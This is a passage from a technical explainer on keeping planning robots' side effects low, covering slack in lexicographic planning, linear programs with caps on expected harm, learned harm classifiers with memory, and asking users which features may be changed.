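$$V^\pi(s_0)-V^*(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\ell(S_t)\right]\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\eta=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\eta=(1-\gamma)\delta$, the right-hand side equals $\delta$. So if no single action loses more than $\eta$, the whole plan can't lose more than the slack $\delta$, no matter how many states the robot passes through. Wray and colleagues prove the same bound by substituting the largest permitted loss at each step.

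The bound is a worst case, which a plan reaches only by losing the full share at every step, forever. An errand of at most $n$ steps can lose no more than $\delta(1-\gamma^n)$, which for ten steps at $\gamma=0.95$ is 40% of the slack.

### One detour against many small ones

Take a discount factor of 0.95 and a slack of 5. The local slack is

$$\eta=(1-0.95)\times 5=0.25$$

Suppose the robot can protect a rug with a single detour that has a loss of 1, and that it takes the fastest route everywhere else. By the formula above, the total loss is at most 1, a fifth of the slack. The planner still bars the detour because its loss exceeds the limit of 0.25 for each state. A policy that lost 0.25 in each of four different states would pass, even if it lost just as much in total and protected nothing.

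The slack would have to be at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20, to allow a detour that costs 1. That is also the discounted total of a cost of 1 at every step forever, so the user would have to accept a slack larger than the cost of any trip whose steps each cost 1. The local slack shrinks further if the planner gives more weight to the future. It is 0.05 at $\gamma=0.99$, and it is zero without discounting, so the ranking is strict again.

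In the driving test, if the discount factor were 0.95, 10 seconds of slack would leave half a second per intersection. Each road adds a fixed 5 seconds for lights, turns and traffic, so a route with one extra road would normally exceed the local slack.

The rule is also strict because its guarantee holds from every state, including those the robot will never reach from its actual start. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise calls the lexicographic approach conservative because it checks the constraints for each possible initial state. A limit that applies only from the actual start allows more plans, but the best plan can then depend on where the robot starts.

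### The box-pushing robot under the local rule

Saisubramanian and colleagues estimate the slack for the whole plan, but the planner they describe uses the local rule. The following calculation, which is not theirs, checks whether that slack can ever allow a detour. It assumes that every push succeeds and takes one unit of time, and that the discounting is the same throughout.

A route of $m$ steps then has a discounted cost of $(1-\gamma^m)/(1-\gamma)$. If the fastest route has $n$ steps and the fastest harmless one has $n+k$, the estimated slack and the local slack are

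$$\delta=\frac{\gamma^n(1-\gamma^k)}{1-\gamma},\qquad \eta=(1-\gamma)\delta=\gamma^n(1-\gamma^k)<\gamma^n$$

Now suppose that the robot is $m$ steps from the goal, with $m\le n$, and considers an action that makes the rest of its route $j$ steps longer. The loss is

$$\frac{\gamma^m(1-\gamma^j)}{1-\gamma}\ge\gamma^m\ge\gamma^n>\eta$$

So the planner bars the action, even if it adds only one step. The robot starts $n$ steps from the goal and each permitted action brings it one step closer, so the same argument applies at every point on the way. Under these assumptions, the estimated slack never allows a detour.

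In the three-route example, the estimated slack of about 2.71 discounted minutes gives a local slack of about 0.14. Adding even one step at the start loses 0.60, which is more than the local slack allows. The way around loses the full 2.71 in the state where the robot chooses its route, so the planner would need a slack of 54 to allow it, even though a robot that never delivered the box would have a discounted cost of only 20.

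The driving problem gives the same result. With three puddles on the route, a slack of 3 becomes a local slack of 0.15, but slowing down for one puddle requires 1, so the car would splash through all three. Srivastava and colleagues' robot failed to wrap its box for the same reason.

The robots of Saisubramanian and colleagues may have avoided so much harm because some detours on a grid add no steps. A robot that has to go five cells east and five cells north has 252 equally short routes, and even a planner that ranks the objectives strictly can choose the least harmful one. If pushes sometimes fail, an action may also add a step only with a small probability, and so lose less than the local slack on average. A solver with a looser local slack would explain the results too, and Wray and colleagues say that the bound can be relaxed in practice.

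### What happens when the local slack is looser

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, consider the safe values of local slack generally too tight to express what users want. They report that Pineda and colleagues came to a similar view and found that a planner can still be useful if it ignores the bound, though it loses its guarantee.

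Without the guarantee, however, the robot may never finish its task. Suppose a wall closes off the way around the rug and someone raises the local slack from 0.25 to 1. If the robot waits for one minute at the start, it loses 0.60, which the planner now allows. The planner chooses to wait because both remaining routes do some damage and waiting does none. A minute later the robot is in the same state, so it waits again, and it never delivers the box. Its discounted time cost is 20 instead of 8, a loss of 12 when the user had allowed 5.

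The local rule evaluates each wait as if the robot were about to set off, without counting how often the robot has already waited. According to Miura and colleagues, Pineda and colleagues showed that restricting actions locally can produce plans arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

Researchers still use local restrictions, often with a very small slack. For example, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps the actions in each state whose values are within a small tolerance of the best, and considers only those actions for the next objective. This works for catching near-ties between actions, but a user who would accept a five-minute delay to keep a rug clean needs a different method.

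### One limit for the whole plan

Pineda and colleagues turn the ranking into a series of constrained problems. The planner first minimises the task cost. It then adds the slack to the minimum cost and uses the sum as an upper limit on task cost while it minimises damage. If there is a third objective, the planner also limits damage in the same way while it minimises that objective.

A linear program can solve each of these problems exactly. Each variable $x_{s,a}$ is the expected number of times that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ before it reaches the goal. Miura and colleagues call these variables occupation measures. Both expected costs are weighted sums of them. For example, a push that costs 1 and happens 2.5 times on average adds 2.5 to the expected cost.

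The numbers must also describe a possible trip. Write the expected number of departures from a state and arrivals in it as

$$\text{out}(s)=\sum_a x_{s,a},\qquad \text{in}(s)=\sum_{s',a}x_{s',a}\,T(s',a,s)$$

The robot leaves every ordinary state as often as it enters it, leaves the start once more than it enters it, and arrives at a goal once. With $C_T$ for time and $C_D$ for damage, the second problem is

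$$\begin{aligned}\min_x\;&\sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}\,C_D(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\;&\text{out}(s)-\text{in}(s)=0\quad\text{for }s\notin G\cup\{s_0\}\\ &\text{out}(s_0)-\text{in}(s_0)=1,\quad \sum_{s\in G}\text{in}(s)=1,\quad x_{s,a}\ge 0\\ &\sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}\,C_T(s,a)\le V_T^*(s_0)+\delta\end{aligned}$$

Only the last line limits the delay, and it limits the total. A detour that adds 5 to the delay in one state uses as much slack as five detours that add 1 each. To turn the solution into a policy, the planner takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x_{s,a}/\text{out}(s)$.

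A solver can apply the local rule without the programmer noticing. Gurobi, for example, has a built-in option for ranked objectives that accepts a tolerance. For problems with whole-number variables, the tolerance limits how much a higher-ranked objective may get worse. For ordinary linear programs, it applies to the reduced cost of individual variables, which is the rate at which the objective gets worse when a variable rises from zero. In the planning program, the reduced cost of $x_{s,a}$ is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the same quantity that the local rule restricts. A programmer who wants to limit the loss over the whole plan should therefore write that limit as a constraint.

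Because the planner now controls total time, it can also guarantee that the robot finishes. Miura and colleagues call a policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1. They prove that a proper optimal policy exists if at least one policy is proper and every improper policy has an infinite task cost from the start state. The proof adds the objectives one at a time. The best policy for the objectives so far also satisfies all the limits in the next problem, so that problem has a solution, unlike one with too tight a cap. The solution has a finite task cost, so it must be proper.

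The second condition concerns only the task. The theorem still holds even if a robot can roll around on bare floor forever without doing damage, because each minute adds to its time. If the task cost were electricity and standing still used none, the robot could satisfy every limit without ever delivering the box. Discounting also weakens the protection. At $\gamma=0.95$, waiting forever has a total cost of 20 rather than infinity, so a slack of 12 would allow it in the rug example.

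### Plans that toss a coin

The linear program can return fractions, meaning the robot should choose at random. Miura and colleagues show why with a problem that has only two paths from start to goal. The upper path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower path costs 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3, a planner that must choose one path has to take the upper one, so its second cost is 1. A planner that may randomise takes the lower path with probability 0.3, which raises the expected first cost to the slack of 0.3 and lowers the expected second cost to 0.7.

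The same thing happens with the rug. One minute of slack isn't enough for the edge route, so the best fixed choice is to go straight over the rug and do 6 units of damage. If the robot tosses a coin between the straight route and the edge route, its expected time is 11 minutes and its expected damage is 4 units:

$$\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(12)=11,\qquad \tfrac12(6)+\tfrac12(2)=4$$

The way around is a worse partner for the coin. The robot could afford it only one time in five, which would leave 4.8 units of expected damage. For each whole minute of slack, the three ways of applying the limit give these results:

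| Slack, in minutes | Damage with local slack ($\gamma=0.95$) | Damage with the best fixed route | Expected damage with a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing randomly between routes helps only when the loss limit falls between the values at which a new route becomes allowed. When the limit is exactly 2 or 5 minutes, the best plan is a single route.

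Randomising also means that the slack limits the average delay rather than the delay on each delivery. With one minute of slack, the coin-tossing robot takes 12 minutes on half of its trips. The average may be what matters if the robot makes the same delivery every day, but a single delivery with an 11-minute deadline has a 50% chance of being late.

The robot usually needs very little randomness. A linear program that has an optimal solution of this kind has one with no more non-zero variables than independent constraints. Here there is one constraint for each state the robot visits, plus one for the time limit. The robot can therefore follow an optimal plan that chooses at random in at most one state and uses a fixed rule everywhere else. Each further ranked objective adds one more limit, and possibly one more state with a random choice.

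Lexicographic value iteration and standard weighted-sum solvers cannot find such plans, because both return one action per state. Even at a weight where two routes tie, a weighted-sum solver returns one of them rather than a mixture chosen to fit the slack.

### Why the best fixed plan is hard to find

A user may still prefer a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Miura and colleagues grant that such policies can be useful when people need to interpret them. But requiring a deterministic policy makes planning harder. Pineda and colleagues used an earlier result by Eugene Feinberg on constrained problems to show that computing the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving every such problem would also give fast solutions to many other problems for which none are known.

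A row of rugs makes the difficulty visible. Suppose the robot has to pass three rugs and can go over or around each one:

| Rug | Extra time to go around | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 minutes | 8 units |
| Second | 3 minutes | 5 units |
| Third | 3 minutes | 5 units |

With 6 minutes of slack, the robot does the least damage, 8 units, by crossing the first rug and going around the other two, which uses all 6 minutes. The detour around the first rug prevents the most damage per minute, but taking it leaves only 2 minutes, too little for either of the other detours, and the robot does 10 units of damage.

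Choosing detours in this way is the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, and any instance of it can be written as a row of rugs. Small cases are easy, but each additional rug doubles the number of combinations, and no simple rule always picks the best one.

If the robot may choose at random, the simple rule works. The robot always goes around the first rug and goes around the second with probability two-thirds, which uses the remaining 2 minutes of slack on average. The expected damage is 6.7 units, less than any fixed plan can achieve within the slack.

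### The two methods side by side

Miura and colleagues compared optimal plans with those produced by lexicographic value iteration on three kinds of problem. In the first, a rescue vehicle looks for a survivor on a grid, minimising time first and fuel second. In the second, a racing car minimises time, then changes in velocity, then entries into unsafe areas. In the third, a hybrid car plans its route and decides when to run its petrol engine.

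On a 4×4 rescue grid, the plans found by lexicographic value iteration jumped from one trade-off to another as the slack grew, while the optimal plans traded time for fuel more gradually. The three-route example shows the same pattern.

The differences on the racetracks were smaller. On one track, lexicographic value iteration failed to give up any time for the lower objectives, but its scores on those objectives did not differ significantly from the optimal ones. On the other two tracks, both methods reached similar values, though lexicographic value iteration's values fluctuated more. The hybrid car showed a similar trend.

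In these comparisons, Miura and colleagues gave the local rule the same numbers as the global limit, without multiplying by $1-\gamma$, so the local planner had a looser restriction than the safe local slack and no guarantee. This is a fair test of how people might use the local rule in practice, but the similar scores on the racetracks are no evidence that the rule would do as well with the safe slack.

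More slack doesn't always improve every objective, even when the plans are optimal. More slack on time may allow a smoother drive, which sets a tighter limit on smoothness when the planner turns to the third objective, avoiding unsafe areas. That objective can get worse as a result. This can't happen with only a task and one side-effect objective, because extra slack only adds to the available plans.

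The main drawback of the exact method is its computing time, because a plain linear program has to include every state, even those that no sensible plan would visit. Miura and colleagues avoid this with heuristic search, which starts from the initial state and adds others only when the current best plan leads to them. At the edge of the explored region, the search uses estimates of the remaining cost that are never too high, so it doesn't discard a good plan. They add a step that collects such estimates for all the objectives while solving the task alone, and reuse them in the later problems.

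On the racetracks, with a slack of 1 on each of the first two objectives, the results for one version of the search were:

| Track | States in the full problem | Plain linear program | Heuristic search | States generated by the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 74,636 | 812.6 s | 26.0 s | 3,429 |
| Symmetric | 61,862 | 142.3 s | 47.7 s | 3,803 |
| Track 1 | 14,270 | 84.7 s | 81.1 s | 7,818 |

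The search saves time when it can ignore most of the states. On the last track it generated more than half of them and was barely faster. It also has to solve a new linear program each time it adds states. On the symmetric track with a slack of 0.1, a basic version without the reused estimates took 379 seconds, compared with 58 seconds for the plain program.

The advantage was largest on 5×5 rescue grids. One set of 30 random problems averaged almost 90 million states each. The plain program solved none of them within an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory, while the search versions solved 26 to 28, depending on the version and the slack. On the problems that all the search versions solved, these versions generated only about 3,300 to 6,000 states on average.

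### Learning the ranking by trial and error

All these planners need a model of the world. In reinforcement learning, an agent has no such model and learns from the rewards it receives as it acts. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of each action in each state. The lexicographic version applies a local rule to these estimates, so it has the same problems as local slack.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of the same form as Wray and colleagues' bound. If the agent accepts a loss of up to $\tau$ in each state, its eventual loss on the top objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. Their guarantee that the agent learns the best policy under a strict ranking requires $\tau$ to be smaller than every difference between the values of two actions in the same state. They acknowledge that nobody can generally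 know this limit in advance. They intend the method for strict rankings and use the tolerance to absorb estimation errors.

Tercan and Prabhu study thresholds instead of slack. With slack, a user might ask the agent to take at most 20% longer than the fastest route, whereas with a threshold, the user might ask it to arrive within 30 minutes. Once the agent meets the threshold, it ignores further improvement on that objective and chooses among the remaining options by the next objective.

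Thresholded Q-learning was already known to fail when the higher objective accumulates along the way. If the robot has used 12 minutes of a 15-minute limit, it can't take that into account, because its state records where it is but not how long it has been travelling. Tercan and Prabhu add another case, in which the top objective is to reach a goal and the lower one scores the path but gives the agent no reason to finish. Many side-effect problems have this structure.

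They demonstrate the failure in a small maze with bad tiles. The agent receives a reward $R$ only at the goal and should avoid the tiles on the way. With discounting and a threshold of $R$, only the final step into the goal meets the threshold. Everywhere else the task still counts as unsatisfied, so the agent pursues the goal and ignores the tiles. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could always reach the goal later, so it never has to reach it. The robot that waits forever beside the rug has the same problem. Tercan and Prabhu note that replacing the threshold with a uniform slack leads to similar contradictions.

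Lexicographic Q-learning with slack is nevertheless used to limit side effects. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) applies it to harm that arises when several agents interact, and reports less harm than with methods in which the agents don't collaborate.

The alternative that Tercan and Prabhu propose judges the policy as a whole. Their agent adjusts the parameters of its policy a little at a time, in the direction that improves its expected total reward. This direction is the gradient. The agent works on the top objective until it meets the threshold, then turns to the next. From then on it changes each step so as to protect what it has achieved. If $u$ is the direction of the step and $\nabla F_j$ is the gradient of a higher objective that the agent has to protect, the angle between them must satisfy

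$$\angle(u,\nabla F_j)\le\frac{\pi}{2}-\Delta$$

With $\Delta=0$, the step may be perpendicular to the gradient. An infinitely small step in that direction would leave the higher objective unchanged, but a step of finite size can make it worse. A larger $\Delta$ keeps the step closer to directions that improve the higher objective. Tercan and Prabhu prove that the protected objectives never get worse if the objectives are smooth and concave and the steps are small enough. A neural network policy's performance is not generally concave, so the proof doesn't cover their experiments.

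In a maze where avoiding bad tiles took priority over speed, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90 of 100 trials. When reaching the goal took priority over avoiding the tiles, as it would for a side-effect planner, 4 of 10 runs did. Thresholded Q-learning fails on both kinds of problem. On a larger benchmark with six objectives, the new method found the desired outcome with a suitable $\Delta$, while thresholded Q-learning and the version with $\Delta=0$ did not. Tercan and Prabhu used one of the simplest gradient methods, whose estimates are noisy, and they expect more stable methods to do better.

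## Setting a cap on side-effect cost

Slack limits how much time the robot may lose but sets no limit on the damage that remains. With a cap, the planner looks for the best task value among the policies whose expected side-effect cost is at most $c$. A linear program like the one in the previous section solves this problem too, and the best plan may again involve a random choice.

### Matching caps with slacks

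When the robot has to commit to one route, a whole range of caps leads to the same plan as a range of slacks. If it may choose at random, every cap from 0 to 6 units has exactly one matching slack:

$$\delta=\begin{cases}\tfrac12(6-c) & \text{if } 2\le c\le 6\\[2pt] 2+\tfrac32(2-c) & \text{if } 0\le c\le 2\end{cases}$$

A cap of 4 units therefore gives the same plan as 1 minute of slack, which is to choose between the straight route and the edge route by a coin toss. A cap of 1 unit gives the same plan as 3.5 minutes of slack.

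The formula describes the frontier of this particular room. Someone who sets a limit once and then leaves the robot to work in changing rooms will notice a difference. Suppose one user sets a cap of 2 units, another sets a slack of 2 minutes, and both robots use fixed routes:

| Change in the room | Cap of 2 units | Slack of 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Edge: 12 minutes, 2 units | Edge: 12 minutes, 2 units |
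| The edge route now takes 14 minutes | Edge: 14 minutes, 2 units | Straight: 10 minutes, 6 units |
| The edge route now does 3 units of damage | Around: 15 minutes, no damage | Edge: 12 minutes, 3 units |
| Furniture blocks the edge route | Around: 15 minutes, no damage | Straight: 10 minutes, 6 units |

The changes affect the delivery time under a cap and mostly affect the rug under slack. The choice between a cap and slack therefore depends on which quantity the user needs to rely on.

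### When no plan fits under the cap

If a wall blocks the way around the rug, a cap of zero rules out every plan, because even choosing randomly between the other two routes does at least 2 units of damage on average. With 5 minutes of slack instead of a cap, the robot would still deliver the box along the edge.

The lowest workable cap is the least damage a policy can do while still completing the task. A planner can compute it by minimising damage alone, so nobody has to find it by trial and error.

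A cap of zero is impossible to meet only because the robot has to deliver the box. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) justifies its feasibility assumptions by noting that real applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. If the model rewards delivery but doesn't require it, the planner will return a plan to stand still, and the user may not realise that the cap was too tight.

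### What an average leaves open

The cap applies to expected damage, which is an average over many runs. Take the room where furniture blocks the edge route, and let the robot choose at random. Under a cap of 2 units, the best plan is to go straight over the rug one time in three and around it otherwise:

$$\tfrac13(6)+\tfrac23(0)=2,\qquad \tfrac13(10)+\tfrac23(15)\approx 13.3$$

The plan meets the cap, but every third delivery does 6 units of damage, three times the cap. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a starker case. A policy with no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10 has an average cost of 10. It satisfies a cap of 25, even though one run in ten has a cost of four times the cap.

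A guarantee that a cost limit holds "with high probability" can be misleading. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves such a guarantee for an agent that is still learning, and explains that the probability refers to the learning process. If learning goes well, the expected cost stays within the limit, but the cost of a single run can still exceed it.

Tetteh and Fleming also measured the problem in five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cap of 25. The worst 10% of runs had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the cap. Most of the policies also exceeded the cap on average across all runs, so these figures partly reflect training that failed to satisfy the constraint. The clearest example of the problem is an algorithm called CPO, whose average cost on one task was 19, under the cap, while its worst runs averaged 139. It also did the task badly, with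 a return of 2.9 when three of the other algorithms reached about 25.

Stricter constraints did not fix this where hazards were dense, because the agents' returns collapsed before their worst runs came within the cap. On two simulated running tasks, however, training with a lower cap brought the worst runs within the limit without ruining performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control over the worst runs depends on whether the agent can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful.

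A user who cares about each run can demand more. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a constraint that has to hold with probability 1. Without discounting, it reads

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\left[\sum_t C_D(S_t,A_t)\le c\right]=1$$

With the edge route blocked and a cap of 2 units, only the way around remains. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares a cap on expected damage with a cap on the damage in every run, using a tiny problem where one action earns reward and does damage. Under a cap of $c$ on expected damage, the best policy chooses this action with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. If the cap is 5, the probability is 5/6, and about a third of runs do more than 5 units of damage while a sixth do none. Under the stricter cap, every run does exactly 5 units.

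To stop at exactly 5, the agent has to track how much damage it has already done. A state that records only the robot's position doesn't contain this information.

### Harm that depends on what came before

Some side effects depend on earlier actions even when the user would be content with an average. In a driving test by Srivastava and colleagues, a mild side effect occurs when a car drives fast through puddles, with no pedestrians nearby, for more than 25% of its route. If a route has twelve cells and four of them have puddles, three puddles make up exactly 25% of the route, so the side effect occurs only if the car drives fast through all four.

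No penalty on single actions can express this rule. One splash is harmless at any of the four puddles, so the penalty for each has to be zero, which makes the total penalty for splashing at all four zero as well. A small penalty per splash would discourage the fourth, but it would also make the car slow down to avoid harmless splashes.

Srivastava and colleagues give the planner a small memory in the form of the finite state controller mentioned earlier, which moves between a handful of nodes as the trip proceeds. For a limit of two splashes, the nodes could stand for zero, one, two, and more than two splashes so far. A limit set as a share of the route is harder to track because both the number of splashes and the length of the trip vary, so a small controller can only approximate it.

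The designer supplies a function that translates each step into a few true-or-false statements, such as whether there is a puddle with pedestrians nearby and whether the car is going fast. The controller reads this description, $\sigma$, instead of the full state. It moves from node $m$ to node $n$ with probability $q(n\mid m,\sigma)$, and when the trip ends it predicts a category of harm: none, mild or severe.

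The robot learns these probabilities from complete trips, each labelled with its category. The labels don't show which nodes the controller should have passed through, so Srivastava and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with missing parts. It alternates between two calculations:

1. Using the current probabilities, estimate how often the controller would have made each move, given the descriptions and the final label. Call this expected count $N(m,\sigma,n)$.
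2. Reset the probabilities to match the counts:

$$q(n\mid m,\sigma)=\frac{N(m,\sigma,n)}{\sum_{n'}N(m,\sigma,n')}$$

The probabilities of the final categories come from the same kind of count.

In box-pushing, with 75 training trips, a four-node controller classified 67% of new trips correctly and an eight-node controller classified 91%. In driving, with 300 training trips, accuracy rose from 67% with four nodes to 89% with seven.

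### Planning with the controller's memory

The planner then treats the controller's node $u$ and the world's state $s$ as one combined state. Its transition probabilities are

$$P(u',s'\mid u,s,a)=T(s,a,s')\;q\big(u'\mid u,\sigma(s,a,s')\big)$$

The task reward still depends only on $s$ and $a$, so the original task model is unchanged. The robot's action in a given place can now depend on the node. For example, it might drive fast through a puddle early in the trip but slow down for the same puddle after several splashes.

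Let $V_1^{\pi}$ be the expected task reward and $V_1^{*}$ its highest possible value. Let $F_k^{\pi}$ be the expected discounted frequency of harm in category $k$, as the controller predicts it, and let $\alpha_k$ be the cap for that category. The constrained MDP is

$$\max_{\pi}\;V_1^{\pi}(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F_k^{\pi}\le\alpha_k\ \text{for each harmful }k,\qquad V_1^{*}(s_0)-V_1^{\pi}(s_0)\le\delta$$

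This combines caps with slack, but the slack can now only rule out a plan as too slow. It can't lead the planner to a different plan, because the planner already looks for the best task value under the caps. With a cap of zero and 4 minutes of slack, the box-pushing robot would have no plan, because the only clean route takes 5 extra minutes. With slack alone, it would take the edge route or mix it with the way around.

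Discounting also loosens any cap above zero. The controller reports the category at the end of the trip. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, harm at the end of a 30-step trip counts for about three quarters of its actual frequency, so a cap of 10% would permit harm on about 13% of such trips.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 15×15 grids. In box-pushing, the robot can go around the rug or wrap the box. Dirtying between 1% and 25% of the rug is mild, and dirtying more is severe. In the driving problem, going fast through a puddle with pedestrians nearby is severe, and the mild category is the one described above. The comparisons were a policy that ignored side effects and the lexicographic planner of Saisubramanian and colleagues, both with learned penalties and with a perfect model of single-action harm. With both caps at zero, the share of 10,000 simulated runs that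 caused mild or severe harm was:

| Problem and slack | Task only | Lexicographic planner, perfect action model | Controller and caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing, 15% | 97% | 97% | No plan found |
| Box-pushing, 20% or 25% | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| Driving, 15% to 25% | 100% | 99% | 0% |

These differences are large, but they are weak evidence of the value of the controller's memory. The local slack makes the lexicographic planner fail even when harm is tied to single actions. Memory is also nearly unnecessary in box-pushing because the caps are zero. Unless the rug covers more than a hundred cells, one dirty cell counts as a mild side effect, so a planner that banned every push that dirties the rug would also score zero. A better test would compare the controller with a planner that applies its slack to the whole plan but has no memory, on problems where some harm is acceptable.

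A cap on predicted harm is also only as reliable as the prediction. In a version of the driving problem where harm was tied to single actions, a four-node controller with a cap of zero still caused splashing in about 5 of the 10,000 runs.

Later methods need less information from the people who label the trips. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) uses labels that mark only whether a trip, or part of one, was safe. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) learn from similar labels and estimate the factor $p_t$ by which each step $t$ multiplies the chance that the trip is still acceptable. The predicted chance for the whole trip is the product of these factors. Each $p_t$ depends on a summary of earlier steps, so it can be near 1 for a second splash and near 0 for a tenth.

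Their agent limits how often trips are unacceptable, rather than limiting the expected side-effect cost. In the experiments, at least 90% of trips had to be acceptable. In the rug example, a trip could count as acceptable if it causes at most 2 units of damage. When furniture blocks the edge route, the robot may then cross the rug on one delivery in ten, compared with one in three under the cap on expected damage. The rule doesn't limit how much damage the robot can do on the remaining 10% of trips.

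Low and colleagues also assume that once a trip becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable. A limit on the number of splashes fits this assumption, but the 25% rule doesn't, because a car that has splashed through a third of its route so far can still bring the share down by driving on dry road.

### Locked features and questions

A cap of zero on average damage rules out damage in every run, because damage can't be negative. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies such a cap to everything the agent has no permission to change.

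The method describes the world as a list of features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet, and sorts them into three groups. The agent may change free features and must never change locked ones. The remaining features are unknown, meaning the agent doesn't know whether the user minds changes to them, so it treats them as locked until someone tells it otherwise. The planner enforces this by requiring the expected number of visits to be zero for every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

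Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, and many don't matter. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest path crosses a carpet. If the carpet is off limits, the robot would move a box and open a door. If it can't move that box either, it would move another, and if it can't do that, it would walk around the boxes and open the same door. None of these plans involves a third box or another door, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. The algorithm finds the relevant features by locking the features that the latest plan changes, planning again, and repeating this for the possible combinations. It skips combinations for which an earlier plan is still the best.

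The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has a safe plan and can ask about a limited number of features to find a better one. It chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Let $u(Q,F)$ be the value of the best safe plan after asking about the features $Q$, when the features $F$ are in fact free. The maximum regret is

$$\text{MR}(Q)=\max_{Q',F}\left[u(Q',F)-u(Q,F)\right]$$

where $Q'$ is any other question of the same size. Suppose the robot has its 15-minute way around the rug, a 10-minute route over the rug and a 12-minute route that leaves a door open. It may ask about one feature. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the rug is locked and the door was free, which costs 3 minutes compared with asking about the door. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the rug was free, which costs 5 minutes. So it asks about the rug.

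This rule needs no estimate of how the user will answer, which is convenient but sometimes wasteful. If the rug has a 1% chance of being free and the door a 90% chance, asking about the rug saves 0.05 minutes on average, compared with 2.7 for the door.

In simulations with ten carpets on a 6×6 grid, the algorithm's questions were as good as those from an exhaustive search and took less time to find. The algorithm's advantage over simpler methods was largest when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few.

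### When the robot has no safe plan

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts without a safe plan. The robot has to reach its goal, so standing still doesn't count as a plan. It first needs to find out whether a safe plan exists, so regret is no longer the right measure. It asks one question at a time until it has a safe plan or can prove that there is none.

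Suppose both routes to the goal cross a doormat. One then crosses the rug, and the other leaves a door open. The doormat has a 50% chance of being free, and the rug and the door each have a 60% chance. If the robot asks about the doormat first, a no rules out both routes, so it needs only 1.7 questions on average. It needs 2.24 if it starts with the question most likely to get a yes.

The algorithm scores each question by its expected progress towards either outcome. To find a plan, the robot needs at least one free feature from every smallest group that would block all routes if locked. Here the groups are the doormat alone, and the rug together with the door. To prove that no plan exists, it needs a locked feature on every route. The doormat belongs to one of the two groups and lies on both routes, while the rug belongs to one group and lies on one route:

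$$\text{doormat: }0.5\cdot\tfrac12+0.5\cdot\tfrac22=0.75,\qquad \text{rug: }0.6\cdot\tfrac12+0.4\cdot\tfrac12=0.5$$

In simulated grids with 10 to 14 carpets, this score and a more elaborate one both led to nearly the fewest possible questions and took a fraction of the computing time.

If the answers rule out every route, the robot tells the person that it can't reach the goal safely, and stops. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that this is unsuitable when the robot should finish the task and keep unavoidable harm as low as it can. If the way around is blocked and the rug is locked, the box stays where it is, even though the edge route would deliver it with 2 units of damage. When a clean route exists but takes ten times as long, the 2018 method would probably ask about the rug, because such a long detour makes the regret of not asking very large. But it would ask only whether the robot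 may change the rug at all, so a user who would accept 2 units of damage but not 6 couldn't say so.

When a planner stops, the person hears about the problem before anything is damaged, whereas a planner with slack goes ahead and its owner may learn of the conflict only after the rug is damaged. Early warning matters most when the damage would be permanent or serious. But stopping is harmless only if leaving the task undone is harmless. A robot carrying medicine through a hospital shouldn't abandon its delivery to protect a carpet. Zhang and colleagues tested their questions only in simulation, so they have no evidence on how often people would rather have the job done anyway.

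If the harm would be mild, a robot that has proved no safe plan exists could compute the least harmful plan and offer it to the person. Here, that plan takes 12 minutes and leaves some dirt along the edge of the rug. This requires solving one more planning problem, and the person could then accept the damage, clear the way around the rug, or leave the box where it is. If the only remaining route would injure someone, the robot should stop.

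## One planner for the task, another for the side effects

Clearing the way around the rug differs from slack, a cap or a question because it changes the routes the robot can choose from. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this kind of remedy environment shaping. This is the "decoupled objectives" arrangement mentioned earlier, in which the robot plans only its task and a person makes small changes to the room to reduce the harm.

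The method suits a robot that has no information about the damage, or whose software only the manufacturer can change. Amazon has made similar changes in its warehouses to help its robots work better, covering skylights to reduce glare and moving air conditioning units so they blow to the side.

### Two objectives and two tolerances

Let $E$ be the current room and $E_0$ the original one. The robot considers only the task:

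$$\min_{\pi}\;V_T^{\pi}(s_0\mid E)$$

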